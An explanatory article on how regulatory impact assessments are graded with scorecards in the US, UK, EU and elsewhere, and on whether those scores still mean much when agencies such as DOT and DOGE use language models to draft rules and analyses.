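# Grading AI-Drafted Rules with Regulatory Impact Assessment Scorecards

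## Impact assessments and the AI-drafted rules they are used to judge

A regulatory impact assessment is a document in which a government department sets out the likely effects of a proposed rule. It describes the problem the rule addresses, compares ways of dealing with it, and estimates the costs and benefits of each. Americans call it a regulatory impact analysis, and both names shorten to RIA. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union all require one for their more important rules, and each has an oversight body that reviews other departments' assessments. Researchers and some oversight bodies also grade assessments with a scorecard, a fixed list of criteria with a scale.

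The rules are mostly detailed law that departments write under powers from a legislature, such as how much gas an oil well may leak or how often an airline must inspect an engine. In the United States, departments have begun to draft some of them with large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The same systems can draft a rule's impact assessment. If that assessment earns a high score, a busy official may well take the score as proof that the draft rule is sound.

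### What an impact assessment contains

*A Primer on Regulatory Impact Analysis*, from the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, lists four elements that an analysis needs at minimum. The agency describes the problem, usually a market failure (a case where private buying and selling leaves people worse off than they could be). It states the outcome it wants, discusses other ways of getting there, and carries out a cost-benefit analysis of each to identify the option with the largest net benefit. An analyst also needs a baseline, meaning a forecast of the world without the rule, and the document should lead to a choice that the agency can explain.

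Suppose a regulator is thinking of requiring better brakes on freight trains. The problem is that a railway does not bear the full cost when a train derails and spills chemicals on a town. For the baseline, the analyst asks how many trains would get the new brakes anyway; if half would, the rule can take credit only for the other half. The alternatives might include brakes on chemical trains alone, or a lower speed limit. The costs are equipment and maintenance, and the benefits are the derailments that do not happen. For each option the analyst then works out

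Net benefit = Σ (Bₜ − Cₜ) / (1 + r)ᵗ

where Bₜ and Cₜ are the benefits and costs in year t, both counted as differences from the baseline, and r is the discount rate, which makes a dollar in the future count for less than a dollar today. An error in the baseline therefore spoils every figure that comes after it. The agency need not pick the option with the biggest total. Some effects resist pricing, and under the current US order it must only reach "a reasoned determination" that the benefits justify the costs.

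The US Environmental Protection Agency issued its *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the Additional Reconsideration Standards of Performance* (2026) in October for a proposal on oil and gas sites. The analysis starts with a baseline and a profile of the industry, then covers compliance costs, emissions and their effects on health, and market and employment effects. It then compares costs and benefits and discusses what the agency could not quantify. Because the proposal relaxes requirements, the tables show a projected gain in economic surplus and an increase in emissions between 2027 and 2050. The table of contents has no separate heading for the underlying problem or for alternatives, so a grader would have to check whether other chapters cover them.

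This work involves both measurement and value judgement. Data cannot settle whose welfare counts or how much weight to give people not yet born, and the Mercatus Center warns that readers can mistake such judgements for scientific fact. It also notes in its primer that many US assessments omit one or more of the basic elements. That complaint is much older than AI drafting and is a large part of why scorecards exist.

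### Where the requirement came from and what is in force now

President Gerald Ford issued the first US order in November 1974, when inflation was high and many people suspected that regulation was adding to it. The order required agencies to write inflation impact statements. Ronald Reagan made the arrangement permanent in 1981 with Executive Order 12291, which required agencies to prepare a full impact assessment for major rules and submit it to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a small office within the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). In 1993, Bill Clinton replaced that order with Executive Order 12866, which kept its core and is still in force.

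Shrader and Mechanick (2026), in *Engaging Economics Researchers to Improve Regulatory Analysis*, describe how impact assessment works in practice. An agency must prepare an assessment for a rule with an estimated economic effect of $100 million or more. It develops the rule and the assessment at the same time and sends both to OIRA, which circulates them to other agencies for review. The public can then comment, usually for at least 30 days. The agency revises both documents, and OIRA reviews them again before the agency can issue the final rule. In 2025 the Trump administration extended the requirement to more agencies through Executive Order 14215.

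OIRA checks whether analyses meet minimum standards and gives the president control over what agencies do, and these two jobs can conflict. The Mercatus Center judges that OIRA has succeeded at giving the president control but finds its record on the quality of analyses far less clear. OIRA's clearance of a rule is therefore weak evidence that the rule's economic analysis is good, since the office may have cleared it for other reasons.

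The British and European systems both have a body that reviews impact assessments. UK departments write theirs under the government's Better Regulation Framework, and the Regulatory Policy Committee, a panel of outside experts that began work in 2009, publishes opinions on whether they are fit for purpose. The European Commission has assessed the economic, social and environmental effects of its major proposals since the early 2000s. Its Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which dates from 2015, gives each draft assessment a positive or negative opinion, and a proposal normally needs a positive one to go forward. The Commission's assessments mostly concern proposed legislation, while the American ones concern rules that agencies make under existing statutes, and this difference matters for any comparison of scores.

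US agencies follow OMB's Circular A-4 when they carry out the analysis, and the 2003 version is in force. OMB replaced that version with a heavily revised text in November 2023. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the new text applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to the remaining final rules from the start of 2025. OMB withdrew it in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version. The statement in OMB's 2023 notice that the revised text supersedes the 2003 version is therefore out of date.

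The difference between the versions is large enough to change a grade. Shrader and Mechanick point out that the 2003 circular contains little on distributional effects (how costs and benefits fall on different groups) and nothing on discount rates that decline over time. Its standard discount rates, 3% and 7%, are also higher than the 2% in the 2023 version. A $100 million harm that a rule would prevent 30 years from now counts as about $55 million today at 2%, $41 million at 3%, and $13 million at 7%. A grader therefore needs to know which circular the agency was working under before marking it down for its discount rate.

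Not every important rule gets an impact assessment, and a scorecard can't be used where an agency hasn't written one. The orders that require assessments bind agencies only as instructions from the president, and a president's staff can loosen them. The Cato Institute's *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* describes an October 2025 memo in which a senior OMB official, Jeffrey Clark, dropped the analysis requirements for repealing "facially unlawful rules" and set a presumptive review period of 14 days. Others also want to narrow the requirement. Speck (2026), in *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates*, quotes Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant of the Tax Law Center, who argue that the analysis OIRA demands gives no useful guidance for many tax and benefit rules.

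### The rule, the assessment and the score

People often confuse the rule, the assessment and the score. In the example of the brakes, the rule is the text that requires railways to fit them. The assessment is a written prediction of what will happen if they do. The score is what a grader gives the assessment after checking it against a list of criteria.

An impact assessment, the policy it evaluates, and the legal text of the rule can each be good while the others are bad. An agency may adopt a rule even after a careful assessment shows that it will do more harm than good. The assessment still deserves a high score, although the rule is a mistake. A sensible rule may also come with a thin, hurried assessment. A grader who reads only the assessment won't see a missing definition or a wrong cross-reference in the legal text, so these errors don't affect the score.

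A scorecard is reliable to the degree that different graders give the same document the same score, and valid to the degree that the score reflects what people take it to show, which here is the soundness of the analysis or of the rule. A scorecard can be reliable without being valid. For example, graders who only counted pages would agree on the scores but learn nothing about the economics.

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for something that nobody can measure directly. The score is a proxy for the quality of the analysis and, less directly, for the quality of the rule. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a proxy tends to lose its value once people start aiming for it. If a scorecard gives a point for stating costs in money, a writer can earn it by supplying a figure, even one with no sound basis (researchers call this specification gaming). The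 law is about incentives and applies with or without AI, but AI makes it much easier to aim for the score.

### What governments draft with AI

The US Department of Transportation (DOT) has gone furthest in public with AI-drafted rules. In December 2025, more than 100 of its staff, including division heads and senior lawyers, attended a demonstration of the department's version of Gemini. ProPublica reconstructed the event a month later from records and interviews with six staffers. The presenter asked the audience for a topic and entered some keywords, and Gemini produced a document resembling a Notice of Proposed Rulemaking, the filing in which an agency announces a rule it plans to make. One staffer recalled that the document appeared to lack the text that goes into the Code of Federal Regulations, so it may have contained only the explanation of the rule.

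The presenter was not very worried about errors, which the staff would catch, and estimated that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work. One staffer also remembered the presenter calling most of what goes into a preamble "word salad". The preamble is the part of a rulemaking document that gives the agency's reasons, so the remark was about the reasoning as much as the prose.

Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, said at a meeting in January 2026 that he did not want a perfect rule or even a very good one, according to the meeting notes: "We want good enough." The aim was to get a draft out of Gemini in no more than 20 minutes and to go from an idea to a draft ready for OIRA in 30 days. One staffer told ProPublica that the department had already drafted an aviation rule with AI but had not yet published it. Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared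 the plan to handing rulemaking to a high school intern. However, two senior administration officials doubted DOT's claim to be leading a wider federal effort, and one of them attributed the claim to marketing.

A second tool, SweetREX, aims at removing rules. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team that Elon Musk led, presented it in the summer of 2025 to the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD). The legal group Democracy Forward later obtained the slides and the reviewers' guide through a freedom of information request, and these papers, the *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), show the process step by step:

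1. The software takes each section of HUD's regulations, together with the statutes behind it, and tests it against nine criteria. It fills in a spreadsheet, one row per section, with a recommendation to keep or delete all or part of the text.
2. Policy staff mark each finding "agree", "disagree" or "exclude", and lawyers review the result.
3. From the spreadsheet the software drafts a marked-up copy of the regulation, a notice of proposed rulemaking, and a direct final rule, which is a faster route for changes that nobody should object to.
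4. After the public has commented, the software sorts the comments into groups of arguments. Staff choose the arguments they want, and a draft of the final rule arrives by email within minutes.

According to the slides, agency teams "make all the decisions", but the guide favors deletion. DOGE told reviewers to treat elimination as "the default case". To keep a section that the software would delete, a reviewer has to write three or four sentences on why it is essential. Deleting a section that the software would keep takes about one sentence, so staff under time pressure have a reason to choose deletion.

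The economic judgments have even less support. Three of the nine criteria concern economic harm: costs that seem to outweigh public benefits, obstacles to innovation or development, and undue burdens on business. The software therefore has to judge costs and benefits, which the guide calls a "high-level policy consideration", but the slide listing the model's inputs mentions only statutory documents. According to the slides, a "basic economic impact" could be added to the drafts, with a "complex" version to follow in a month or so. No other known government tool comes as close to writing both a rule and its assessment, but the assessment would arrive after the software had already recommended the deletion. DOGE also drew its criteria partly from Executive Order 14219, the order on unlawful rules that Clark's memo reinforces, and repeals of unlawful rules may need no assessment.

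DOGE's estimates of the time saved are hard to believe. One slide says that analyzing more than 100,000 comments takes 10 hours without the tool and 12 minutes with it. In FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled 'regulation extermination' tool to HUD*, a former Labor Department employee said this kind of review often took weeks, even for rules the department was rushing. DOGE also assumed that the entire job of rescinding a rule takes 36 hours of work without AI. Open Banker's *AI for Federal Rulemaking* compares that figure with a rule at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates consumer lending. Seven attorneys and economists worked nearly full-time for more than a year to write that rule. The article grants that a repeal needs a smaller team, but that team would still need more than a week.

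It is uncertain how much SweetREX has been used. James Goodwin and Arvind Salem write in *FAR from the APA*, an essay on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog Notice & Comment, that DOGE ran it over more than a thousand sections of HUD's regulations and "reportedly" wrote 100% of the CFPB's deregulations with it, but they don't list the CFPB rules. A person familiar with the HUD papers told FedScoop that they don't show whether any rule came out of the tool. The papers are good evidence of DOGE's aims but not of what HUD did. HUD's public inventory of its AI uses omits SweetREX.

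Other US cases are known only in outline. Ascher's *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) says the Treasury has reported a tool that can identify regulations to rescind and draft regulatory documents. McQue writes in *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* that the Department of Education is experimenting with AI-assisted drafting. More agencies use AI on public comments than on drafting. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), which excerpts a Bloomberg report from August, describes a tool at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that classifies each commenter as supporting, opposing or neutral on a proposed rule, and a DOT system that sorts comments and detects their sentiment.

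A team in a UK government department built a chatbot to help colleagues write impact assessments, rather than the rules being assessed. *Building an Impact Assessment Assistant part 3*, by the team's technical lead, describes how it was tested. The chatbot finds relevant passages in official guidance and past assessments and uses them to answer questions. Expert economists wrote 60 test questions with model answers and sources, including one on what a high-quality Small and Micro Business Assessment, a standard part of British impact assessments, should include. Software then scored the chatbot's answers on five measures, such as factual accuracy and whether the answer stuck to the retrieved passages. Four of the five used a language model as the grader. Running the full test, by then 62 questions, cost around £2 with GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model.

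The automatic grading often rejected acceptable answers, apparently because the chatbot wrote at greater length than the economists had. The team therefore added user tests, a month-long trial, and an exercise in which data scientists tried to break the system. The 60 questions only show whether the chatbot reports the guidance correctly, so the team is using surveys and case studies to examine whether assessments improve. An assistant of this kind will help an author include what the guidance requires. A reviewer who works from the same guidance will find that content, but its presence doesn't show whether the underlying analysis is good.

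### Why outsiders often cannot tell

Readers usually cannot find out whether AI wrote a particular US rule. Ohio State law professor Bridget Dooling explains in an abstract, posted in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026), that agencies do not acknowledge AI use in specific rulemakings and that AI-generated text can pass undetected. Anyone who wants to challenge a rule because an agency misused AI first has to know which rule to challenge. Courts make this harder through the presumption of regularity, the assumption that officials did their jobs properly unless someone shows otherwise.

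Even before AI, agencies did not normally disclose which staff members wrote a rule or whether an industry group supplied the wording. Agencies also already hire contractors to read and summarise comments, as an essay on Notice & Comment observes, and AI changes the scale and speed of that delegation. Dooling replies that the old secrecy was tolerable as long as people could assume that the agency controlled the writing, and that AI removes the basis for that assumption.

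Federal law requires agencies to publish inventories of their AI uses, but a tool's entry need not identify the rules it helped to write, and SweetREX shows that a tool may not appear at all. Guidance from the National Archives in August 2026 may also reduce the records available. Graham (2026) reports in *National Archives says agencies' AI use does not automatically create federal records* that the guidance sets out when agencies should preserve AI-related material but adopts no single rule for every case. Will (2026) adds in *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* that AI use for "personal convenience" falls outside the retention rules. If agencies read that phrase broadly, they may discard the prompts and early outputs behind a draft before anyone asks for them.

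One remedy is to ask the agency about its AI use during the comment period. In *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking*, Jordan Ascher of the legal group Governing for Impact describes the group's comment on a proposed rule about federal employment. The comment asked the Office of Personnel Management whether it had used AI and, if so, which product and prompts it used, what the output was, and how staff had checked it. Ascher concedes that the law may not require disclosure of every use, but argues that the agency probably owes a reasoned response to a comment that makes the case for disclosure. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) sensibly recommends fuller disclosure the more the model contributes to the substance of a policy rather than its grammar. By that standard, an AI-written cost estimate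 would call for nearly the fullest disclosure.

### What the law asks of an agency's reasoning

The legal duty to give reasons comes from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA), which courts enforce, and it applies whether or not the White House asks for an impact assessment. Under the APA, a court must set aside agency action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". In *State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court said an agency fails this test if it relies on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, ignores an important aspect of the problem, offers an explanation that runs counter to the evidence, or reaches a conclusion too implausible to attribute to expertise.

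Ascher and Lewis, in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, match these failings to known weaknesses of language models. A model that cannot process a long record may misstate the evidence, one that invents facts may put them into the preamble, and one given a slanted prompt may skip an important consideration. Courts already expect an agency that relies on a mathematical model to explain its assumptions and defend its method. Ascher and Lewis reason that an agency using a language model must likewise explain how it chose and prompted the model, how it checked the output and why it trusts the result.

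Ascher and Lewis's larger claim is that the act requires people to deliberate. Agencies may act only after considering the relevant material, and they must respond to significant comments. DOGE's plan allowed 12 minutes for over 100,000 comments, or roughly a hundredth of a second each. Ascher and Lewis doubt that this could count as consideration. They call their analysis provisional and admit that the case they examine, in which officials approve machine output with barely a glance, may be unrealistic. DOGE's former general counsel has written that agencies still need human lawyers and policy experts to do substantial work.

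A sceptic can fairly ask why any of this is special to AI, since courts do not look inside an official's head either. As Goodwin and Salem note, they examine the process by which the agency decided. Ascher's essay on first principles accepts the point and likens a language model to a junior employee whose work needs real review. It adds that an agency should not use a model where checking the output would take as much effort as doing the work. A lawyer can verify that a rule fits one court decision, but would struggle to verify that it fits every relevant precedent. Similarly, a reviewer of an impact assessment can easily check that a cost figure matches its cited source, but may have to redo much of the analysis to find out whether a major cost is missing.

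GovExec's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* reports that Lauren McFerran of the AFL-CIO Tech Institute told a panel in July 2026 that a court looks for a rational connection between the evidence, the agency's reasoning and its decision. An impact assessment, which a scorecard grades, is one of the main places where an agency sets out that connection. For most of the past 45 years, a full and orderly assessment at least meant that analysts had spent months on the problem. A language model can now produce one without those months of work, perhaps from the same prompt that produced the rule, so it is unclear whether a good score on the assessment is still evidence that the draft rule is sound.

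## Choosing a scorecard

Economists built most of the published scorecards to study many assessments at once and see whether government analysis was improving. Oversight bodies built theirs to decide whether a single assessment was good enough to go to ministers. Someone grading an AI-drafted rule has to borrow one of these designs, and the choice determines which faults the score can reflect.

### Yes/no checklists

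The economist Robert Hahn and his colleagues started the checklist approach. In 2007 Hahn and Dudley, in *How Well Does the U.S. Government Do Benefit-Cost Analysis?*, applied 79 yes/no questions from the executive orders on regulatory analysis and OMB's guidelines to 74 impact assessments that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published between 1982 and 1999. Typical questions are whether the assessment states that costs exist, whether it puts a money value on any benefits, and whether it calculates cost-effectiveness, such as the cost per life saved. The grader checks only whether a figure is there, not whether it is right, so another researcher with the same documents should get the same answers.

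The EPA did badly even by this undemanding standard. All 74 assessments monetised some costs, but only about half monetised any benefits. Net benefits were missing from 69%, and 14 examined no alternatives. Lack of data does not explain all the gaps, because the EPA never calculated the difference in 16 of the 39 assessments where it had monetised at least some costs and some benefits. Hahn and Dudley found no clear trend across three presidencies.

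Turning 79 answers into one score requires choosing which answers count. Hahn and Dudley tried two indices. The first was the share of 28 selected questions that an assessment passed. The second used only six questions, about whether the assessment gave a single estimate and a range for total costs, total benefits and net benefits. The correlation between the two indices was 0.71, so either one accounts for only about half of the variation in the other. An assessment's rank can therefore change considerably with the choice of questions, even when everyone agrees on the answers.

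Hahn and Dudley acknowledge that an assessment could earn a perfect score with every estimate wrong, which is the method's main weakness. The checklist did not distinguish between two EPA analyses, giving both high scores. An independent expert had also rated the analysis of the rule on lead in petrol highly, but critics of the ozone standard analysis found that its cost figures lacked support and that the EPA had ignored the protection ozone gives against ultraviolet light. The checklist can also be too harsh. An assessment of a rule that makes firms disclose their chemical releases will probably score low however hard the agency works, because the benefits of information are difficult to price.

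A low score is therefore more informative than a high one, because an assessment without basic figures is unlikely to be good, but an assessment can include them and still be bad. AI drafting probably makes scorecards less useful. A language model rarely leaves a heading empty when it is asked to fill it, so the low scores that used to expose careless work are likely to become rare.

In *Regulatory Quality in the European Commission and the UK*, Fritsch, Radaelli and colleagues (2012) adapted the method for Europe. They scored 477 British assessments from 2005 to 2010 and 251 European Commission assessments from 2005 to 2009, and compared them on items that appeared in both the British and the Commission's official guidance. They worried that many items would be irrelevant to a given proposal. An assessment of an equal pay rule needs to analyse effects on men and women but hardly needs to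 analyse effects on the climate. If an assessment gets a yes on 40% of the items, a plain checklist cannot show whether the drafter was negligent or sensibly skipped irrelevant items.

They recorded a yes whenever the drafter explained why an effect did not need analysis, even in a single line stating that the proposal obviously had no effect on health. This is fairer to short assessments of small rules, but a one-line denial scores the same as a full study, and a language model can write such denials for every item on the list in seconds.

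The European results look much like the American ones. Drafters identified some costs in 93% of the British assessments and 96% of the Commission's. They quantified benefits in 57% of each and monetised them in just under half. Only 30% of the British assessments and 21% of the Commission's gave net benefits or cost-effectiveness. Most of these figures improved over the period, and Fritsch and colleagues concluded that neither government treated assessment as a mere formality. They also warn against ranking countries by such scores, because governments assess different kinds of measures. The British assessments covered measures on subjects ranging from identity cards to the height of garden hedges. The figures also don't show whose estimates were more accurate, which would take studies of what happened after the rules took effect.

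### The Report Card

Jerry Ellig and Patrick McLaughlin of the Mercatus Center wanted to grade how well an agency had done each part of the analysis, so they replaced yes and no with a scale from 0 to 5. Ellig and McLaughlin (2010), in *The Quality and Use of Regulatory Analysis in 2008*, used 12 criteria in three groups:

- **Openness:** how easily a reader can find the documents, verify the data, verify the models, and understand the analysis.
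- **Analysis:** how well the agency deals with the outcomes it wants, the problem behind the rule, the alternatives, and the costs and benefits.
- **Use:** whether the agency shows that it used the analysis and took account of net benefits, and whether it set goals and arranged to collect data for checking the rule's results later.

A 0 means little or no relevant content, and a 1 means a perfunctory statement with little support. A 2 requires some relevant discussion and some documentation. An assessment gets a 3 for reasonably thorough work on some aspects of the criterion and a 4 for reasonably thorough work on most of them. A 5 requires complete work that includes at least one practice worth copying. For the analysis group, the graders scored several sub-questions from 0 to 5 and averaged the scores. They read the preamble as well as the assessment because agencies put their economic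 reasoning in different places.

Rules proposed in 2008 averaged 27 out of a possible 60 points. The Department of Transportation's fuel economy rule scored highest, with 43, and a Social Security Administration rule scored lowest, with 7. Rules on how the government spends money averaged 17, compared with 32 for the rest. The project stopped grading spending rules after 2009.

*Evaluating the Quality and Use of Regulatory Impact Analysis* (Ellig 2016) gives the full results for 130 rules that agencies proposed from 2008 to 2013. All the rules ordered or prohibited something, and nearly all had large economic effects. After 2012 the team cut the Report Card to six criteria. Four grade the analysis of the problem, alternatives, benefits and costs, for a total of 20 points. The other two grade the agency's account of how it used the analysis. The team kept the old sub-questions for these criteria,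 so it could convert earlier scores to the new format.

The mean score for the analysis was 10.7 out of 20. Scores ranged from 2 to 18, and only one rule reached 18. Openness, which the team had dropped, had averaged 12.8 out of 20, probably because almost every agency posts its documents where people can find them. A grader who adds openness to the total is partly rewarding agencies for posting documents online.

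Ellig observes that agencies tend to do reasonably well on criteria that are easy to satisfy and badly on those that take more effort. The table gives the mean score for each of the four analysis criteria, then the share of the 130 rules that scored 4 or 5 on an easy sub-question and on a hard one.

| Criterion | Mean (out of 5) | Easy sub-question | Hard sub-question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | 2.2 | Naming the problem: 42% | Evidence for the agency's theory of it: 13% |
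| Alternatives | 2.7 | Naming some alternatives: 70% | Considering a wide range: 19% |
| Benefits | 3.2 | Naming the outcome: 76% | Evidence that the rule will achieve it: 22% |
| Costs | 2.6 | Estimating what compliance will cost: 56% | Costs from changes in behaviour: 12% |

The Justice Department's 2011 proposal on rape in prisons is an example of the gap. Its assessment documented a terrible problem and put a large money value on the harm, so it would pass a yes/no question on whether the harm was monetised. But the department relied on an advisory commission's list of best practices, which the commission had backed with anecdotes and assertions. There was little or no evidence that the practices had reduced rape in the prisons that used them.

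Most of the easy sub-questions ask for things a language model can produce from general knowledge. It can name a market failure or list three alternatives for nearly any rule. The hard ones usually require data about the particular industry, which the model will not have unless someone supplies it. A high score on the hard sub-questions is therefore better evidence that someone did the analysis.

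Ellig places the Report Card midway between a checklist and a detailed case study of one rule. He notes that the graders did not assess the quality or reliability of the science an agency relied on. An assessment based on a bad toxicology study could score well if the rest of the work was thorough. A score also does not indicate whether the graders thought the rule was efficient, fair or a good idea. The 130 graded rules were less than 1% of the 14,795 that agencies proposed in those years, and OIRA never reviewed most of the others.

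### How the same passage scores on each

The freight train example from earlier shows how far the two methods can part. Suppose an AI-drafted assessment contains this invented passage:

> The Department considered requiring the new brakes only on trains that carry hazardous chemicals. This option would cost $40 million a year and prevent two derailments, a benefit of $50 million. The proposed rule covers all freight trains. It would cost $90 million a year and prevent five derailments, a benefit of $125 million. The Department prefers the proposed rule because its net benefit is $35 million rather than $10 million.

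A grader with Hahn and Dudley's checklist would ask whether the assessment considers an alternative, monetises the alternative's costs, quantifies its benefits, monetises those benefits, and calculates its net benefits. The answer is yes each time, for five out of five. A grader trained on the Report Card might score it like this:

| Sub-question | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Alternatives named | 2 | Only one, though the description is clear |
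| Range of alternatives | 1 | Both options require brakes; a lower speed limit is missing |
| Benefits of alternatives | 1 | Figures with no source or method |
| Costs of alternatives | 1 | A figure with no source |
| Net benefits compared | 2 | A real comparison, but of undocumented figures |

The average is 1.4 out of 5. This passage is among the best in the sample on the checklist, but scores well below the mean of 2.7 on the Report Card.

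The passage also contains an error that could change the decision. It values every derailment at $25 million, although the rule is meant to prevent chemical spills in towns and most freight trains carry no chemicals. Suppose three of the five derailments involve no chemicals and do $10 million of damage each. The benefit of the proposed rule is then $80 million, which is less than its cost, and the narrower option is better. Nothing on the checklist would help a grader find this error. A grader using the 0 to 5 scale can mark it down, but only after noticing it. If the drafter added a plausible citation after each figure, the scores for costs and benefits would probably rise even though the error remained.

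A checklist is still quick to use, needs little training, and lets two offices compare their results. Ellig and McLaughlin accept that their scale is more subjective, less transparent and harder to replicate. To limit these problems, they trained the graders together, had two people score each rule, and published notes explaining every score. They expect that other graders might be harsher or more lenient but would rank the rules in much the same order. They also hoped a graded scale would encourage agencies to look for the best way to do the analysis, whereas a checklist encourages them to tick boxes. OIRA had conceded part of this argument in 2008, when it observed that objective measures can show whether an agency did a type of analysis but may not show how well.

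### Ratings from oversight bodies

Britain's Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC) has to give departments a clear answer, so its main rating has only two values. *RPC opinions and ratings explained* (2025) defines green as fit for purpose and red as not fit for purpose. The committee judges the rationale for intervening, the identification of options, and the justification for the preferred one, and it rates the whole assessment red if any of these is inadequate. In the Report Card total, by contrast, a 5 for benefits can make up for a 0 on the problem.

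The committee also rates two other parts of the document, the monitoring and evaluation plan and the "regulatory scorecard", as good, satisfactory, weak or very weak. Despite its name, the scorecard is the department's own summary of how the proposal affects businesses, households, total welfare and the government's priorities, not a grading tool. A weak rating means that the part gives inadequate support for a decision, but it does not affect the colour, so an assessment can be green even if its account of the rule's effects is poor.

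The meaning of a green rating has also changed. Before September 2023, according to the Regulatory Policy Committee, a final assessment could get a red rating for its estimate of the direct costs to business or for its analysis of small firms. The rationale and the options had only a quality rating. Green ratings from 2022 and 2026 therefore probably measure different things.

The Regulatory Policy Committee's *How the quality of regulatory assessments compares across departments* (2026) gives results for 122 assessments under the new system. The committee rated 70% green when departments first submitted them and 95% green in the end. For most of the remaining 30%, it sent a notice of its concerns and the department revised the document. At the first attempt, the committee found 60% of the housing ministry's assessments and 50% of the Home Office's unfit for purpose. The Department for Transport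 did best, but about one in seven of its assessments failed. The final figure partly reflects the committee's own advice, so the 70% is the fairer benchmark for an unreviewed AI draft.

The Regulatory Policy Committee initially found the assessment for the Financial Services and Markets Bill unfit for purpose, partly because the department had not shown how it narrowed down a long list of options. In a later opinion, the committee rated the summary of effects satisfactory and the monitoring plan weak. A department can write a list of options quickly, with or without AI, but it can't explain how it narrowed the list unless someone compared the options or makes up a comparison.

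A department's rank depends heavily on what the Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC) rates. In *RPC compares the quality of impact assessments submitted by government departments* (2025), the Department for Business and Trade came joint top, with 79% of its ratings good or satisfactory. That comparison rated four areas, including cost-benefit analysis, in 174 assessments published since 2020. The 2026 comparison covers only the summary of effects and the monitoring plan, and the same department came second from bottom, with 32% of its ratings weak or very weak. Its work may have deteriorated, and *RPC examines how the quality of Government analysis has changed over time* (2025) reports a decline across government. But the rated areas also changed, and the published figures don't separate the two explanations.

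These ratings do not cover a policy's merits. In February, the Regulatory Policy Committee (2026) gave a red rating to the assessment of a new standard for rented homes, but said its opinion concerned the evidence and analysis, not the policy itself. A good rating for a monitoring plan also doesn't show that anyone will carry it out. The committee rated 84% of monitoring plans good or satisfactory, yet in November it complained that departments were still failing to carry out legally required reviews of regulations (Regulatory Policy Committee, 2026).

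The European Union's Regulatory Scrutiny Board can give an impact assessment a positive opinion, a positive opinion with reservations, or a negative opinion. After a negative opinion, the Commission's staff must improve the assessment and resubmit it. Danciu, Martens and Marneffe, in *Assessing the quality of European Impact Assessments*, cite research that puts the rejection rate at 39% for first drafts and 7% for second drafts. The board publishes its opinions and reports average quality for each component of an assessment, but it doesn't publish its checklist, so outsiders can't apply the same test to another document. Keeping the checklist secret may make it harder to tailor an assessment to it, though staff who receive the board's recommendations presumably learn much of what is on it.

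Danciu and colleagues built a public alternative with 35 indicators and tried it on 100 Commission assessments from 2016 to 2021. They meant it to record whether each item was present, without labelling any assessment good or bad, so a document meets most of the indicators by including something. The assessments did well by that standard, and 84% considered alternative policy approaches. But only 32% met one indicator that required judgement, which was whether the drafters had used their method of assessment properly.

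New Zealand relies most openly on judgement. Under the Ministry for Regulation's *Quality Assurance of Regulatory Impact Statements* (2025), a panel of usually three people who took no part in the policy work checks whether a document is complete, convincing, consulted on, and clear and concise. The panel then gives one of three ratings, which depend on what ministers can safely do with the document:

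- **"Meets":** it reaches the standard on every criterion.
- **"Partially meets":** it falls short on one criterion, but ministers who know about the gap can still make a reasonably informed decision.
- **"Does not meet":** it falls short on more than one criterion or has a major deficiency, and ministers can't make a properly informed decision from it.

The panel also considers why something is missing. The rating should not suffer if data does not exist and officials disclose this in the document, but it should suffer if they had no time to use available data. If a minister ruled out some options in advance, the panel can acknowledge that officials did their best, but the rating stays low. As in Britain, the panel gives no view on whether the proposal is a good idea.

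Two of New Zealand's rules would help with AI drafts. The panel may ask for the evidence and calculations behind a statement, so it can find out whether any exist. It should also point out unnecessary content, and the suggested length is fewer than 30 pages for a simple proposal and no more than 60 for most complex ones. Most scorecards give no reason to keep a document short, and a language model can easily add pages. But the ministry admits that people without expertise in the subject may struggle to tell whether an analysis is robust. It advises them to check that the approach is clear, reasonable and consistent, and a fluent draft based on poor data could pass that check.

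The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, also scores impact assessment, but it grades national systems rather than individual documents. It scores each country from 0 to 4, with up to one point each for methodology, systematic adoption, transparency, and oversight and quality control. In 2024 the average was 2.3 for primary laws and 2.2 for the more detailed regulations made under them. Oversight and quality control was the weakest area in both. Governments fill in a questionnaire, and OECD staff check the answers. A high score means that a country has good requirements on paper. As Fritsch and colleagues point out, it doesn't show how officials applied them in any one assessment.

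### Adapting a scorecard to the rule

Some rules fit the standard criteria badly. In *Applying the Regulatory Report Card to Tax Regulations* (2025), Bridget Dooling and the tax law scholar Kristin Hickman explain how they will grade US tax rules published between January 2016 and June 2023. In 2018 the Treasury agreed to prepare impact assessments for significant tax rules and send them to OIRA for review, and in 2023 a new agreement ended that review. Dooling and Hickman want to find out whether the quality of the analysis changed while the review was in place. They expect that the Treasury's rules from before 2018, and probably for some time afterwards, would fail if the Report Card were applied strictly.

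They plan to use only the analysis criteria, leaving out openness and use. Many tax rules just define a term, for example by specifying which purchases a business must deduct over several years instead of at once, so it makes little sense to demand proof of a market failure. For the problem criterion, they may therefore give one overall score and skip the sub-questions, which they think would produce unreasonably low marks. They will also give credit for any economic analysis in the preamble, whether the method is conventional or new.

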